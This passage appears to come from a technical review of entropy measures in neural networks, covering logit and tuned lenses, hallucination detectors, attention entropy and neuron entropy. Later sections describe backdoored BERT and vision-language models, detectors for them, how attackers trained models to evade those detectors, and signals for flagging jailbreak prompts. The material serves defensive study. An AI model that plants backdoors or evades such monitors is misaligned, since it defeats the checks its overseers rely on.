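The lens is also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities for each token over a large sample of text and compared them with the model's average final probabilities. They measured the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise from using one distribution to predict outcomes that follow another. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same kind of measure.

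Their correction, the tuned lens, gives each layer a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned vector b_ℓ that translate its coordinates into those of the last layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution. The model stays fixed, and the procedure never uses the correct next token, so training does not push the translators to learn facts that the model lacks. Training a full set takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

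The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model family that Belrose and colleagues tested. They also checked whether the tuned lens depends on the same features as the model. They found the directions in the residual stream that mattered most to the tuned lens at layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, erased each in turn, and measured how much the model's output changed. The directions' influence on the tuned lens and their influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89.

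The entropy of a tuned-lens prediction partly reflects the limits of the translator, so it is not an exact measure of the model's uncertainty at that layer. Because the translator learns to predict the model's final output, high entropy at an early layer means that a linear translation of the vector cannot yet predict what the later layers will do.

The choice of lens can reverse a finding. Belrose and colleagues defined the prediction depth of a question as the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing. On eleven multiple-choice tasks, they compared it with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on every task, between 0.16 and 0.66, so questions the model learned later tended to take more layers to answer. With the logit lens, the correlation was −0.34 on one task and −0.10 on another. Most work on entropy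 profiles nevertheless uses the logit lens, because it needs no training.

### Accuracy, entropy and convergence

In GPT-2, where the logit lens works comparatively well, the entropy of the decoded predictions does not fall steadily as they improve. Buonanno, Rivetti and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Information Distribution in Transformer Architectures through Entropy Analysis*, ran the small, medium and XL versions on 4,626 English sentences, each cut to 40 tokens, and decoded every layer at every position. The share of wrong top tokens fell steadily with depth in all three models. In the medium and XL models, entropy fell through most of the network and then rose in the last one or two layers, even though accuracy was still improving.

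Buonanno and colleagues suggest that the last layers allow for several plausible continuations. This would make sense, since ordinary text usually allows more than one next word and a model that has narrowed its prediction too far should widen it again. Last-layer neurons that change the output's confidence but hardly affect which token ranks first could produce the same pattern. The method itself may have caused some of the rise. The lens formula in this paper also has no final normalisation, and if the code follows it, part of the change in entropy may reflect the length of the vectors. A fall or rise in entropy between two layers is not a reliable sign that the prediction got better or worse.

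Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, tested whether right and wrong predictions converge differently across layers. They gave GPT-2 XL the beginnings of 330 English idioms and instructed it to complete each with one word. At every layer they computed −ln p_ℓ(ŷ), where p_ℓ is the distribution decoded from layer ℓ and ŷ is the token that the model ranks first at the last layer. This value is zero when p_ℓ gives ŷ a probability of 1. At the last layer it depends only on the top token's probability and equals the Rényi entropy in the limit α → ∞.

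The curves for right and wrong completions separated clearly. By the last layer, the average surprise was 0.43 for right completions and 1.91 for wrong ones (probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.15). Brothers and colleagues also tracked the surprise of the idiom's true last word. Its median fell at almost every layer for both right and wrong completions, but for wrong completions it stayed well above zero.

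They conclude that the rate of convergence reflects uncertainty. Their headline AUROC of 0.92 for telling right completions from wrong ones doesn't test this, because it uses only the surprise at the last layer, which anyone can compute from the output without a lens. The experiment doesn't show whether including the earlier layers would improve the result.

The idioms also varied greatly in difficulty. Some prompts were a single common word that could begin many phrases, and these produced the most uncertain predictions. Others contained nearly the whole idiom. A score that measured only how open-ended a prompt was would therefore do well on this test. In a freely written passage about Alan Turing, the score rose at several false dates and places, but it also rose where many continuations were acceptable. Brothers and colleagues say the score seems unable to distinguish these two cases and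 would miss errors the model makes with confidence.

### What an entropy profile reveals

Ali and colleagues use the whole profile. They interpret a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as an expansion, in which more tokens become candidates for the next word, and a fall as a pruning of the candidates. They define the candidates at a layer as the smallest set of tokens that together have 60% of the probability. In the toy model, entropy rises by 0.30 nats between layers 1 and 2 as the candidates expand from one to two, then falls by 0.28 nats between layers 2 and 3 as they are pruned back to one.

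Entropy does not always reflect the number of candidates. The earlier distribution, with 0.9 on one token and the rest spread over 50,000 others, had an entropy of 1.41 nats but only one candidate. Ali and colleagues therefore checked how closely changes in entropy track changes in the number of candidates. The rank correlations were 0.74 and 0.83 in two Llama models and 0.85 and 0.88 in two Gemma models. Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates, which suggests that candidates are added or removed more than they are replaced. These checks support describing entropy changes in terms of candidates, as long as the logit lens decodes something meaningful at the layer being examined.

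Ali and colleagues then compared 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 100 million and 9 billion parameters. Each model generated text from a blank prompt, and they averaged its entropy profiles over the generated tokens. The profiles grouped by family, not by size. In GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell near the end. Profiles within a family lined up when depth was measured as a fraction of the model's layers.

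Ali and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models in the same family compute in a similar way, but they do not know which parts of the design or training cause it. Belrose and colleagues showed that the logit lens works much better on some families than on others, so part of the difference between families may come from how well the lens decodes their middle layers.

The entropy profile also depends on the model's task. Ali and colleagues gave models short children's stories and asked them to continue the story, count its words, or name its main idea or subject. They generated 2,400 prompts, using two wordings of each instruction, placing the instruction before or after the story, and shuffling the story's words in some prompts. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new profile according to the most similar labelled profiles, distinguished the three tasks with an average AUROC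 between 0.95 and 0.98 in six models.

Part of this success may come from the form of the answers, since counting words usually produces a numeral and continuing a story produces a sentence. In a second experiment, two models wrote poems, scientific pieces and chat logs on 150 topics, and the classifier recognised the format with an AUROC of about 0.98 for each model.

The entropies of the middle layers contain information about the task that the output entropy does not. In a variant of the story experiment where Gemma-2-2B-it sampled its text instead of always taking the top token, the AUROC was 0.90 with all layers, 0.86 with the first, middle and last layers, and 0.77 with the last layer alone.

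Profiles were much less informative about whether an answer was right. Ali and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to separate a model's correct answers from its wrong ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.74 for one Llama and one Gemma model with three prompt styles.

This difference matters when training a detector on profiles. Suppose that 80% of the false answers in a training set are full sentences and 80% of the true ones are single phrases. A detector that only told sentences from phrases would have an AUROC of 0.80 on this set without any information about truth, and would do no better than chance on a set where true and false answers had the same form. The same problem can arise in studies that decode the layers to find jailbreaks or lies told on instruction, because the prompts that produce these behaviours also change the task and the format.

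### Skipping the layers where entropy changes most

The experiments so far are correlational. To test whether expansion and pruning affect the answer, Ali and colleagues had six models answer MMLU questions with some layers skipped, meaning that those layers added nothing to the residual stream. For each question, they ranked the layers by how much entropy rose at each one, skipped the top 10% to 50% of all layers, and measured accuracy. They repeated this with the layers where entropy fell most, and with layers chosen at random.

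In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping expansion layers also did more harm than skipping pruning layers. The exception was Gemma2-2B-it, where skipping pruning layers did considerably more harm. Its base version, which has the same architecture but no instruction training, followed the majority pattern, and so did the larger instruction-trained Gemma model. Neither architecture nor instruction training therefore explains the exception by itself, and Ali and colleagues do not identify the cause.

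The collapse in the Llama models may have little to do with expansion. Belrose and colleagues deleted the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time and found that only the first was crucial, while deleting any other barely affected the model's predictions. Llama profiles start low and climb to a plateau, so their largest rise may often fall in the first few layers. If it does, the experiment may have shown that early layers are indispensable, whatever they do to entropy. Skipping random layers controls for the number of missing layers but not for their depth. A better control would compare skipping the layer with the largest rise against skipping its neighbours.

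### TriLens

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is a detector for false answers that uses layer-by-layer entropies. At each layer, it applies the logit lens, including the final normalisation, to three vectors: the one attention adds to the residual stream, the one the feed-forward network adds, and the stream after both additions. This gives three entropies per layer, or 84 for a model with 28 layers. A small neural network, trained on labelled examples, turns these entropies into a score.

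The entropy of the attention vector or the feed-forward vector alone measures how sharply that one addition favours particular tokens. It isn't the entropy of a prediction that the model makes at any point. Because normalisation discards length, an addition too small to affect the stream counts as much as a large one. Yang and colleagues accept that these readings are not predictions and justify using them by the results.

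The experiments used three instruction-trained models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) and 10,000 examples from each of four question sets, half labelled correct and half hallucinated. The question sets were TriviaQA; HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated and correct answers; SQuAD2.0, which includes questions that its passages do not answer; and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the three models.

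| Question set | Length-normalised output entropy | SAPLMA | ICR Probe | TriLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.66–0.74 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.77–0.84 | 0.91–0.93 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 0.62–0.68 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.91–0.93 |
| HotpotQA | 0.67–0.73 | 0.77–0.83 | 0.79–0.84 | 0.92–0.94 |
| TriviaQA | 0.59–0.70 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.81–0.91 |

Training accounts for part of the gap between TriLens and output entropy. Output entropy is a single number computed without labels, while TriLens learned from 8,000 labelled examples in each question set. SAPLMA and ICR Probe are fairer comparisons because they are also trained. SAPLMA is a small network that takes a model's activations as input, and ICR Probe uses one number per layer that measures how the layer changes the residual stream. TriLens beat both in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA,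 where SAPLMA scored 0.83 and TriLens 0.81.

Yang and colleagues retrained the detector with some of the entropies left out. These are the averages over the 12 combinations:

| Entropies used | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Residual stream only | 0.868 |
| Residual stream and attention output | 0.897 |
| Residual stream and feed-forward output | 0.893 |
| All three | 0.909 |

Most of the performance comes from the residual-stream entropies, which form an ordinary entropy profile. Adding either of the other two entropies helped in all 12 combinations, and using all three was always best. To test whether the gain came only from having more inputs, Yang and colleagues gave a linear probe three copies of the residual-stream entropies, and this made practically no difference. Adding a measure of how much the attention and feed-forward readings disagreed at each layer raised the average by only 0.001.

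A detector can also compare each layer's decoded distribution with the final layer's, instead of measuring the entropy of each. With Llama-3-8B, a detector built on these differences scored 0.76 to 0.89 across the four sets, below TriLens on every one. Combining the two detectors barely changed the TriLens scores.

The exact scores are less certain than the table suggests. In separate control experiments, which Yang and colleagues describe as following the same protocol, the full TriLens detector averaged 0.869 instead of 0.909. On HaluEval with Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.84 in one set of experiments and 0.91 in the other. Repeated runs of the main experiment varied by only about 0.005, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, and the paper does not explain them. The methods ranked in much the same order in both sets of experiments.

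### Whose answers TriLens judged

Yang and colleagues ran each model once over a fixed text and recorded its activations, whereas a hallucination detector is meant to judge text the model wrote itself. They took the labels for HaluEval and SQuAD2.0 directly from the datasets. For HotpotQA and TriviaQA, they mention only a fixed preprocessing procedure, without saying who wrote the answers or how they were judged.

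The labels in both datasets describe the supplied text rather than mistakes by Gemma, Qwen or Llama. HaluEval's labels mark whether a supplied answer, written by someone other than the tested model, is false. SQuAD2.0's labels mark whether a passage contains the answer to a question, so a detector may score well there by recognising unanswerable questions.

This changes the task and may make it easier. A model usually gives its own wrong answers a fairly high probability, but a supplied wrong answer may be something it would never have produced, and the conflict with what the model has learned may show up in the middle layers. Supplied wrong answers can also differ from the right ones in length or style, and entropy profiles are good at detecting such differences.

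Perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token, had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.59 on HaluEval, so the detector must be using something other than how improbable the models found the false answers. The results by layer suggest that some of what it uses is superficial. With one residual-stream entropy as the score, the best layer for Gemma was the second of 42 on HaluEval and the third on SQuAD2.0, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75. It seems unlikely that so early a layer has compared an answer with stored facts. On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, however, the best layer was the last or the one before it in all three models.

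Yang and colleagues attribute the difference in depth to whether a model must recall facts or can find them in the text it is given, which could also be true. They have some evidence that their detector does not rely purely on superficial cues. When trained on one question set and tested on another, it still averaged 0.85, compared with 0.74 for ICR Probe and 0.68 for SAPLMA. Cues specific to one dataset's style should not transfer this well, though several datasets could share a cue such as answer length.

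To settle this, a test would need to grade answers that each model wrote itself, then compare right and wrong answers of similar length and form. The MMLU test by Ali and colleagues comes closer, since the models chose their own answers and every answer was one of four options. Its AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.74 are well below those of TriLens. The comparison is loose because the MMLU test used a simpler classifier, different questions and only the residual stream, but the lower scores are a reason not to expect an AUROC of 0.9 on a model's own answers.

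## Entropy of attention weights

Attention heads need no lens, because their weights already form a distribution. If a head at some position gives weight aⱼ to token j, its attention entropy there is

H = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ

The sum runs over the n tokens that the head can look at, so the entropy is at most ln n.

This maximum rises as the text gets longer, so some researchers divide the entropy by it. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this normalised version, H / ln n, which runs from 0 to 1. The paper sets it to 0 when only one token is visible, because dividing by ln 1 would mean dividing by zero. The table shows both versions for two simple heads.

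| Head | 10 visible tokens: raw, normalised | 1,000 visible tokens: raw, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every visible token | 2.30, 1.00 | 6.91, 1.00 |
| Equal weight on four tokens, none elsewhere | 1.39, 0.60 | 1.39, 0.20 |

A raw entropy of 2.30 nats is the maximum in the short text, which has ten tokens. In the long text, it means that the head effectively attends to ten tokens out of a thousand. Raw values from prompts of different lengths are therefore not comparable. Dividing by the maximum entropy for each length corrects this for the first head, but it makes the second look three times as concentrated in the long text, even though that head effectively attends to four tokens in both. It is safest to compare prompts of similar length.

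### Low entropy and the attention sink

Attention entropy measures how many positions a head reads from, not how sure the model is of its next word. A head may have low entropy because it attends to the one name that a pronoun refers to, or because it always attends to the previous token. A head with high entropy may be combining evidence from a whole paragraph, or it may score all the tokens about the same.

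Low entropy can also mean that a head is contributing almost nothing. In many language models, some heads put nearly all their weight on the first token, whatever that token is, and researchers call it an attention sink. The usual explanation is that the weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to put its weight somewhere. The first token is visible from every position, and the value vector that the head reads from it is often very short, so reading it adds little to the residual stream. Sink tokens often also have massive activations, which are a few residual-stream entries far larger than the rest.

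Two attention heads can have the same entropy but outputs of very different lengths. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.97 and three other tokens 0.01 each, its entropy is 0.17 nats. If the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 5, the head's output has a length of at most 0.25. A second head with the same value vectors gives the 0.97 to one of the other tokens and 0.01 to each of the rest. Its entropy is also 0.17 nats, but its output has a length of at least 4.7.

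Leaving out the first token and rescaling the remaining weights raises the first head's entropy from 0.17 to 1.10 nats, the maximum for three tokens. Average entropy across many heads can therefore depend heavily on whether the calculation includes the sink.

### Entropy collapse in training

Very low attention entropy can also accompany failed training. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, tracked attention entropy during training, averaging it over positions, heads and examples. One of their main test cases was the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Every image gives the same number of patches, so raw entropies are comparable across images.

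Sharp dips in entropy coincided with oscillations in the training loss. When Zhai and colleagues doubled the learning rate, the entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged. They called this pattern entropy collapse.

To test whether the link was causal, they cut a temperature from 1 to 0.1 partway through training, which multiplied all the attention scores by ten. Doing this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, brought entropy close to zero and made training unstable. At epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, but it ended with lower accuracy. Multiplying the scores also changes the gradients, so the experiment shows that oversized attention scores can destabilise training, but not that low entropy does so by itself.

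Zhai and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the entropy of one row of attention weights over T tokens:

H ≥ ln(1 + (T − 1)β) + σ√(T(T − 1)) β / (1 + (T − 1)β), with β = exp(−σ√(T/(T − 1)))

Here σ measures how large the attention scores can become, given the weights and the inputs. With 100 tokens, the bound is 4.61 nats at σ = 0, 2.48 at σ = 5 and 0.05 at σ = 10. Moderate growth in the scores is therefore enough to make collapse possible, though the bound doesn't imply that it will happen.

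Their remedy rescales each weight matrix by its largest singular value and a learned factor. With a standard recipe, training diverged under seven of eight combinations of settings, but with the remedy it converged under all eight. The remedy changes every linear layer, not just attention, so this result also doesn't show whether the higher entropy caused the improvement.

### Attention and output entropy in the same answer

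The length problem affects the finding in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* that attention entropy rose during answers in all four small models tested on TruthfulQA. The study used raw entropy, and the number of visible tokens grows with every token a model writes. Average answer length ranged from 26 tokens for the DeepSeek model to 431 for Qwen.

The average lengths of the prompts and answers allow a rough correction. The table compares the first and last fifths of each answer, and its third column gives the raw attention entropy divided by ln n, with n taken at the middle of each fifth.

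| Model | Raw attention entropy | Normalised, estimated | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.45 → 2.12 | 0.33 → 0.36 | 0.87 → 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.05 → 2.62 | 0.59 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.77 → 2.05 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.53 → 0.002 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.53 → 2.25 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.25 → 0.50 |

After the correction, attention entropy rises slightly in one model, stays level in another and falls in two. The study describes the raw rise as attention becoming more diffuse in every model, but much of that rise may only reflect the text getting longer.

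The study's other conclusion, that attention entropy and output entropy are separate quantities, holds with either version. Gemma and DeepSeek had similar normalised attention entropies that fell by similar amounts, but Gemma's output entropy doubled while DeepSeek's fell almost to zero. Two researchers also labelled the answers for truthfulness, but the study reports attention entropy by model, not separately for true and false answers, so it doesn't test whether attention entropy can detect errors.

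Averaging over layers also hides large differences between them. In Qwen, the mean attention entropy was 3.15 nats in the second layer and 0.84 in the twenty-fifth.

### Backdoors in BERT

Attempts to detect backdoors show how much such averaging matters. A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or image pattern, that an attacker trained it to respond to. A defender may want to know whether a downloaded model has a backdoor, usually without knowing the trigger, or whether a particular input contains a trigger.

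Average attention entropy looks unpromising for detecting backdoors in BERT, an older transformer used mostly to classify text. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) averaged attention entropy over all heads in BERT models with different backdoors, found similar patterns, and concluded that such measurements would not expose the attack. The average attention to special tokens, such as the separator between sentences, also looked much the same in clean and backdoored models.

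Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, likewise describe attention on clean inputs as normal. They measured attention weights, not entropy, and the average weight per token on clean sentences was 0.039 in clean models and 0.040 in backdoored ones. This agreement is weak evidence because the weights at each position sum to one, so the average over all the tokens of a 25-token sentence is 1/25, or 0.04, however the heads distribute attention.

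Once the trigger was present, it received an average attention weight of 0.125 in backdoored models and 0.042 in clean ones. In the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention, the figures were 0.89 and 0.21. Lyu found that entropy also fell in the heads whose attention moved to the trigger. An average over all heads can easily miss such a local change. If entropy falls by 2 nats in two of the 144 heads in the standard version of BERT, the average falls by only 0.03 nats.

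### Differences between heads on triggered images

In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) look for triggers in individual images by comparing attention heads with one another instead of averaging them. In a Vision Transformer, they take the attention from a summary token to the image patches, rescale each head's weights to sum to one, and compute two scores in every layer: the variance of the heads' entropies and the average overlap between the heads' attention maps. They take each score's maximum across layers and flag the image if either maximum exceeds its threshold.

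The two scores suit different kinds of trigger. Suppose three heads each have an entropy of 4 nats on a clean image. A conspicuous patch may draw all three to the same spot and lower each entropy to 1 nat. The average falls and the overlap rises, but the variance stays at zero. A faint pattern spread over the whole image may affect the heads unevenly and give entropies of 3, 4 and 5 nats, which leaves the average at 4 but raises the variance to 0.67.

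Huang and colleagues tested each score alone against four attacks. The table gives the share of triggered images each score caught and, in brackets, the share of clean images it wrongly flagged.

| Attack | Trigger | Entropy variance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | Patch | 80.4% (1.1%) | 100% (0.5%) |
| TrojViT | Patch | 44.2% (1.8%) | 90.4% (4.2%) |
| BadCLIP | Patch | 89.5% (0.2%) | 100% (0.02%) |
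| BadVision | Faint, over the whole image | 96.0% (3.0%) | 0% (0%) |

Entropy variance was thus essential for only one of these attacks and added almost nothing for the others. The false-alarm rates were also higher than expected. Each threshold is three standard deviations above the mean score on 128 clean images from an unrelated collection, so it should flag about 0.15% of clean images if the scores follow a bell curve. The combined detector flagged 0.17% to 5.9% of clean images with the default collection and 3% to 12% with photographs of food.

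Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the model to keep the scores normal. Suppressing the entropy variance cut BadVision's success rate from 99% to 35%, but the detector then caught none of the triggered images. This result is hard to reconcile with their claim that the two scores are unavoidable fingerprints of a backdoor.

### One layer, image tokens and clean inputs

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, report that attention entropy can reveal a backdoored model even without the trigger. They studied two vision-language models, LLaVA and Otter, which pass image tokens to a language model along with the text. Their method has four steps:

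1. Run the suspect model and the developer's original model on the same 200 clean images.
2. In the first layer of the language model, take the last token's attention to the image tokens only, and rescale it to sum to one.
3. Compute the entropy and average it over the heads and the generated tokens.
4. Measure how far each image's value lies from the original model's typical value, and flag the suspect if these distances separate the two models with an AUROC of at least 0.8.

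Step 2 also removes any attention sink in the text. For step 3, Ge and colleagues use Tsallis entropy, which with their setting is 1 − Σ pⱼ². They built 96 backdoored models and 96 benign ones, using the same training settings for both but clean data for the benign models. The method flagged none of the benign models and detected 97% of the backdoored ones on average. Two of the three families of attack were easy to detect. For the third, ShadowCast, the method detected 88% of the backdoored models in one version of the attack and 94% in the other.

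This result is compatible with the work on BERT because the measurements differ. The BERT average covers all heads, so it mixes every layer and every token. Ge and colleagues isolate one layer and one kind of token, and compare two models on identical images. The layer matters because the first one gave the best detection for 80 of the 96 backdoored models, and the signal weakened quickly in deeper layers. Nobody has shown that an equally narrow measurement would work on BERT, which has no image tokens to isolate.

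Tsallis entropy performed better than Shannon entropy on ShadowCast, with an average AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.80. Ge and colleagues attribute this to Tsallis entropy's greater sensitivity to the tail of the distribution, but it squares the probabilities, which gives small weights less influence, as in the Rényi entropy at α = 2. A more likely reason is that the changes lie in the patches with the most attention.

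The comparison with matched benign models shows that the method does not simply detect any further training. It might still flag a harmless model adapted to very different material, such as medical scans. Weak backdoors were also harder to find. When only 0.14% of the training examples were poisoned, the attack succeeded 16% of the time and the AUROC was 0.77, below the threshold. An attacker who penalised unusual entropy during training lowered the AUROC to 0.81, just above the threshold, and the backdoor still worked 70% of the time.

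### Attention entropy on jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Dang and colleagues compared several signals for recognising such prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used 650 prompts from seven jailbreak collections and 550 harmless prompts that sound risky. They measured attention entropy at one layer per model, averaging over its heads and the latest eight positions. They set each threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless prompts in the training data, then measured detection on other prompts.

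| Signal | Caught before the first output token | By step 4 | By step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 36.0% | 45.5% | 75.1% |
| Next-token entropy | 4.9% | 8.2% | 16.0% |
| Attention entropy relative to the prompt, accumulated over steps | 41.8% | 64.9% | 77.3% |

Attention entropy worked best early on with Qwen and Gemma, where it caught many role-play prompts, requests in other languages and requests hidden inside another task. The accumulated score, which tracks how far attention entropy moves from its level in the prompt, mainly helped catch prompts sooner. It worked only after its direction was fitted to the data. A version that flagged only high values caught almost none of the jailbreaks.

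A positive case is any prompt from a jailbreak collection, whether or not the model produced anything harmful. The signal may therefore reflect the form of the prompts more than their purpose. Role-play jailbreaks can run to hundreds of words, while the harmless prompts are mostly short questions. Dang and colleagues normalise entropy over at most the latest 128 tokens, which limits but does not remove the effect of length. A head that attends equally to four tokens has a normalised entropy of 0.41 when 30 tokens are visible and 0.29 when 128 are. For a head with a sink, entropy can instead jump once the text passes 128 tokens, because the first token drops out of the window. Testing harmless prompts with the same length, language and role-play framing would show how much detection depends on the request itself.

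## Entropy of individual neurons and layers

Attention weights form a distribution by design, but the activations of a layer's neurons do not. Researchers measure the entropy of neurons in two ways, which are easy to confuse. Layer entropy takes one input and measures how evenly the activity is spread over a layer's neurons. Single-neuron entropy takes one neuron and measures how widely its value varies over many inputs. (Neither is the matrix-based entropy of a set of activation vectors. The term "entropy neuron" is unrelated too, as it means a neuron that adjusts the output's confidence.)

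In a table of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron, layer entropy is computed from a row and single-neuron entropy from a column. Suppose a layer of three neurons produces (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5) on three inputs. Applying a softmax to each row gives a layer entropy of 0.08 nats for each input. Each neuron takes the value 5 once and 0 twice, so its entropy is 0.64 nats. If all three inputs produced (5, 0, 0), the layer entropy would still be 0.08 nats, but each neuron's entropy would be zero.

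### A softmax over a layer's neurons

Researchers often compute layer entropy by applying a softmax to the activations, as if they were logits. For the vector (2, 0, 0, 0), the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and the entropy is 0.92 nats. Scaling the vector changes the entropy, even though the first neuron remains the only active one. Multiplying by ten lowers the entropy to nearly 0, and dividing by ten raises it to 1.38, just below the maximum of 1.39.

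The softmax also gives weight to neurons with zero activation, because exp(0) is 1. In a layer of 2,048 neurons where one has an activation of 2 and the rest are at zero, the entropy is 7.62 nats, which is the maximum to two decimal places. If the active neuron's activation rises to 10, the entropy falls to 0.94 nats. A high layer entropy can therefore mean that many neurons are active or that the activations are small.

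The next layer takes the activations themselves as input, and the network does not sample a neuron from this distribution. A pattern of many active neurons can represent one definite class, so high layer entropy is not evidence that the network is uncertain.

*Neurons Activation Visualization and Information Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Chen, 2019) is an early study of entropy in individual layers. Wang and Chen ran small image classifiers on test images of a single class, averaged each neuron's output over the images, and computed entropy from the softmax of the averages. In the networks that classified well, entropy fell from one fully connected layer to the next. In one that reached only 39% accuracy, it first rose slightly. Deleting the layer where it rose increased accuracy to 63%, and deleting another raised it to 66%. Wang and Chen suggest using entropy to decide how many layers a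 network needs, but they did not test the effect of deleting a layer where entropy behaved normally. Averaging before the softmax can also raise the entropy. If two images produce outputs of (10, 0) and (0, 10), each output has an entropy near zero, but their average, (5, 5), has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

### Universal adversarial perturbations

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most of the images it is added to. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses the label. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) compared layer entropy on the same images with and without such patterns. In a ResNet50 classifier, the two sets of entropies were similar in the early layers, overlapped in the middle layers and separated clearly in the deep layers, where the perturbed images had lower entropy.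 Across seven classifiers, the average difference was 16.7%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a few features from the pattern dominate the prediction. Larger activations could also cause part of the drop in entropy, because they sharpen a softmax even when each neuron's share of the activity stays the same. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial patches produced unusually large feature vectors. Dividing the activations by their sum would remove the effect of scale and help separate the two explanations.

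Their defence, Democratic Training, fine-tunes the classifier on images that lower its entropy:

1. Take a clean image and repeatedly adjust its pixels, within a small limit, to reduce the entropy of a layer near the output.
2. Train the classifier to give both the clean image and the adjusted one the correct label.

This defence needs at most 5% of the original training images and no knowledge of the attacker's target. On average, it cut the attack's success rate from 79.4% to 2.8% and raised accuracy on perturbed images from 12.6% to 69.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 percentage points. Against four other ways of generating the patterns, it reduced average success rates of 50% to 79% to below 3%. TRADES, an established method of training on adversarial images, reduced the success rate to 2.2% and gave higher accuracy on perturbed images (81.6%), but it lowered accuracy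 on clean images by 11 points.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the attack depends on low entropy by adding a term to the attacker's objective that rewards high entropy. The table shows some of the results on ResNet50, where clean images had an entropy of 7.1.

| Weight on entropy | Entropy of perturbed images | Attack success, original model | Attack success, repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
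| 0 | 5.62 | 76.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 6.35 | 76.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 7.07 | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.9 | 7.43 | 56.8% | 0.0% |

With a weight of 0.5, the attacker restored the entropy almost to its clean value, and the attack's success rate fell by only half a percentage point. These patterns therefore often lower entropy but can work without doing so, and an attacker could easily evade an alarm based on low entropy. Democratic Training still worked against the patterns with normal entropy.

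The repaired models were less secure against new patterns built specifically for them, which succeeded 23.6% of the time on average and 40.9% on the worst model. Entropy also failed to separate clean and perturbed images in a VGG19 classifier when the attacker wanted any wrong label rather than a particular one. Democratic Training reduced the success of such attacks from 91% to 30% on average.

### Histograms of one neuron's values

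The entropy of a single neuron has a more natural interpretation, because the neuron's values over a set of inputs form a distribution. But a histogram estimate still depends on the bin width. If the bins are so narrow that each of 1,000 values falls in its own bin, the estimate is ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, whatever the values are.

Entropy is also sensitive to outliers when a fixed number of bins spans the range from the smallest to the largest value. If 1,000 activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten bins give an entropy of 2.30 nats. Adding one activation of 10 stretches the range so that nearly all the others fall into the first bin, and the entropy drops to about 0.01 nats.

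*On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (Mostafa and Mondal, 2021) uses histograms to track the entropy of neuron activations in image classifiers during training. To remove the effect of each neuron's scale, Mostafa and Mondal divided its activations by their total over the training set. They then ignored the zeros, sorted the remaining values into bins of equal size and added up the entropies of all the neurons. On four datasets, the summed entropy fell as training accuracy rose, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.95 over 20 checkpoints.

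Two control networks trained on randomly shuffled labels showed positive correlations instead, of 0.22 and 0.57. But these networks barely learned, reaching 12% and 11% accuracy on their training data, so there was little change in accuracy to correlate with entropy. The relationship was also unreliable within classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, entropy computed from one class at a time correlated positively with accuracy for seven of the ten.

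### Entropy over classes

A histogram of a neuron's activations doesn't show which inputs produced which values. Mostafa and Mondal expected a neuron that responds to only one or a few classes to have a histogram with a clear peak, but a neuron that responds to every class can have the same histogram. Suppose cats make up a tenth of the images, and one neuron outputs 1 for every cat and 0 for everything else. Another outputs 1 for a random tenth of the images in each of the ten classes and 0 for the rest. With the zeros counted, both histograms have an entropy of 0.33 nats.

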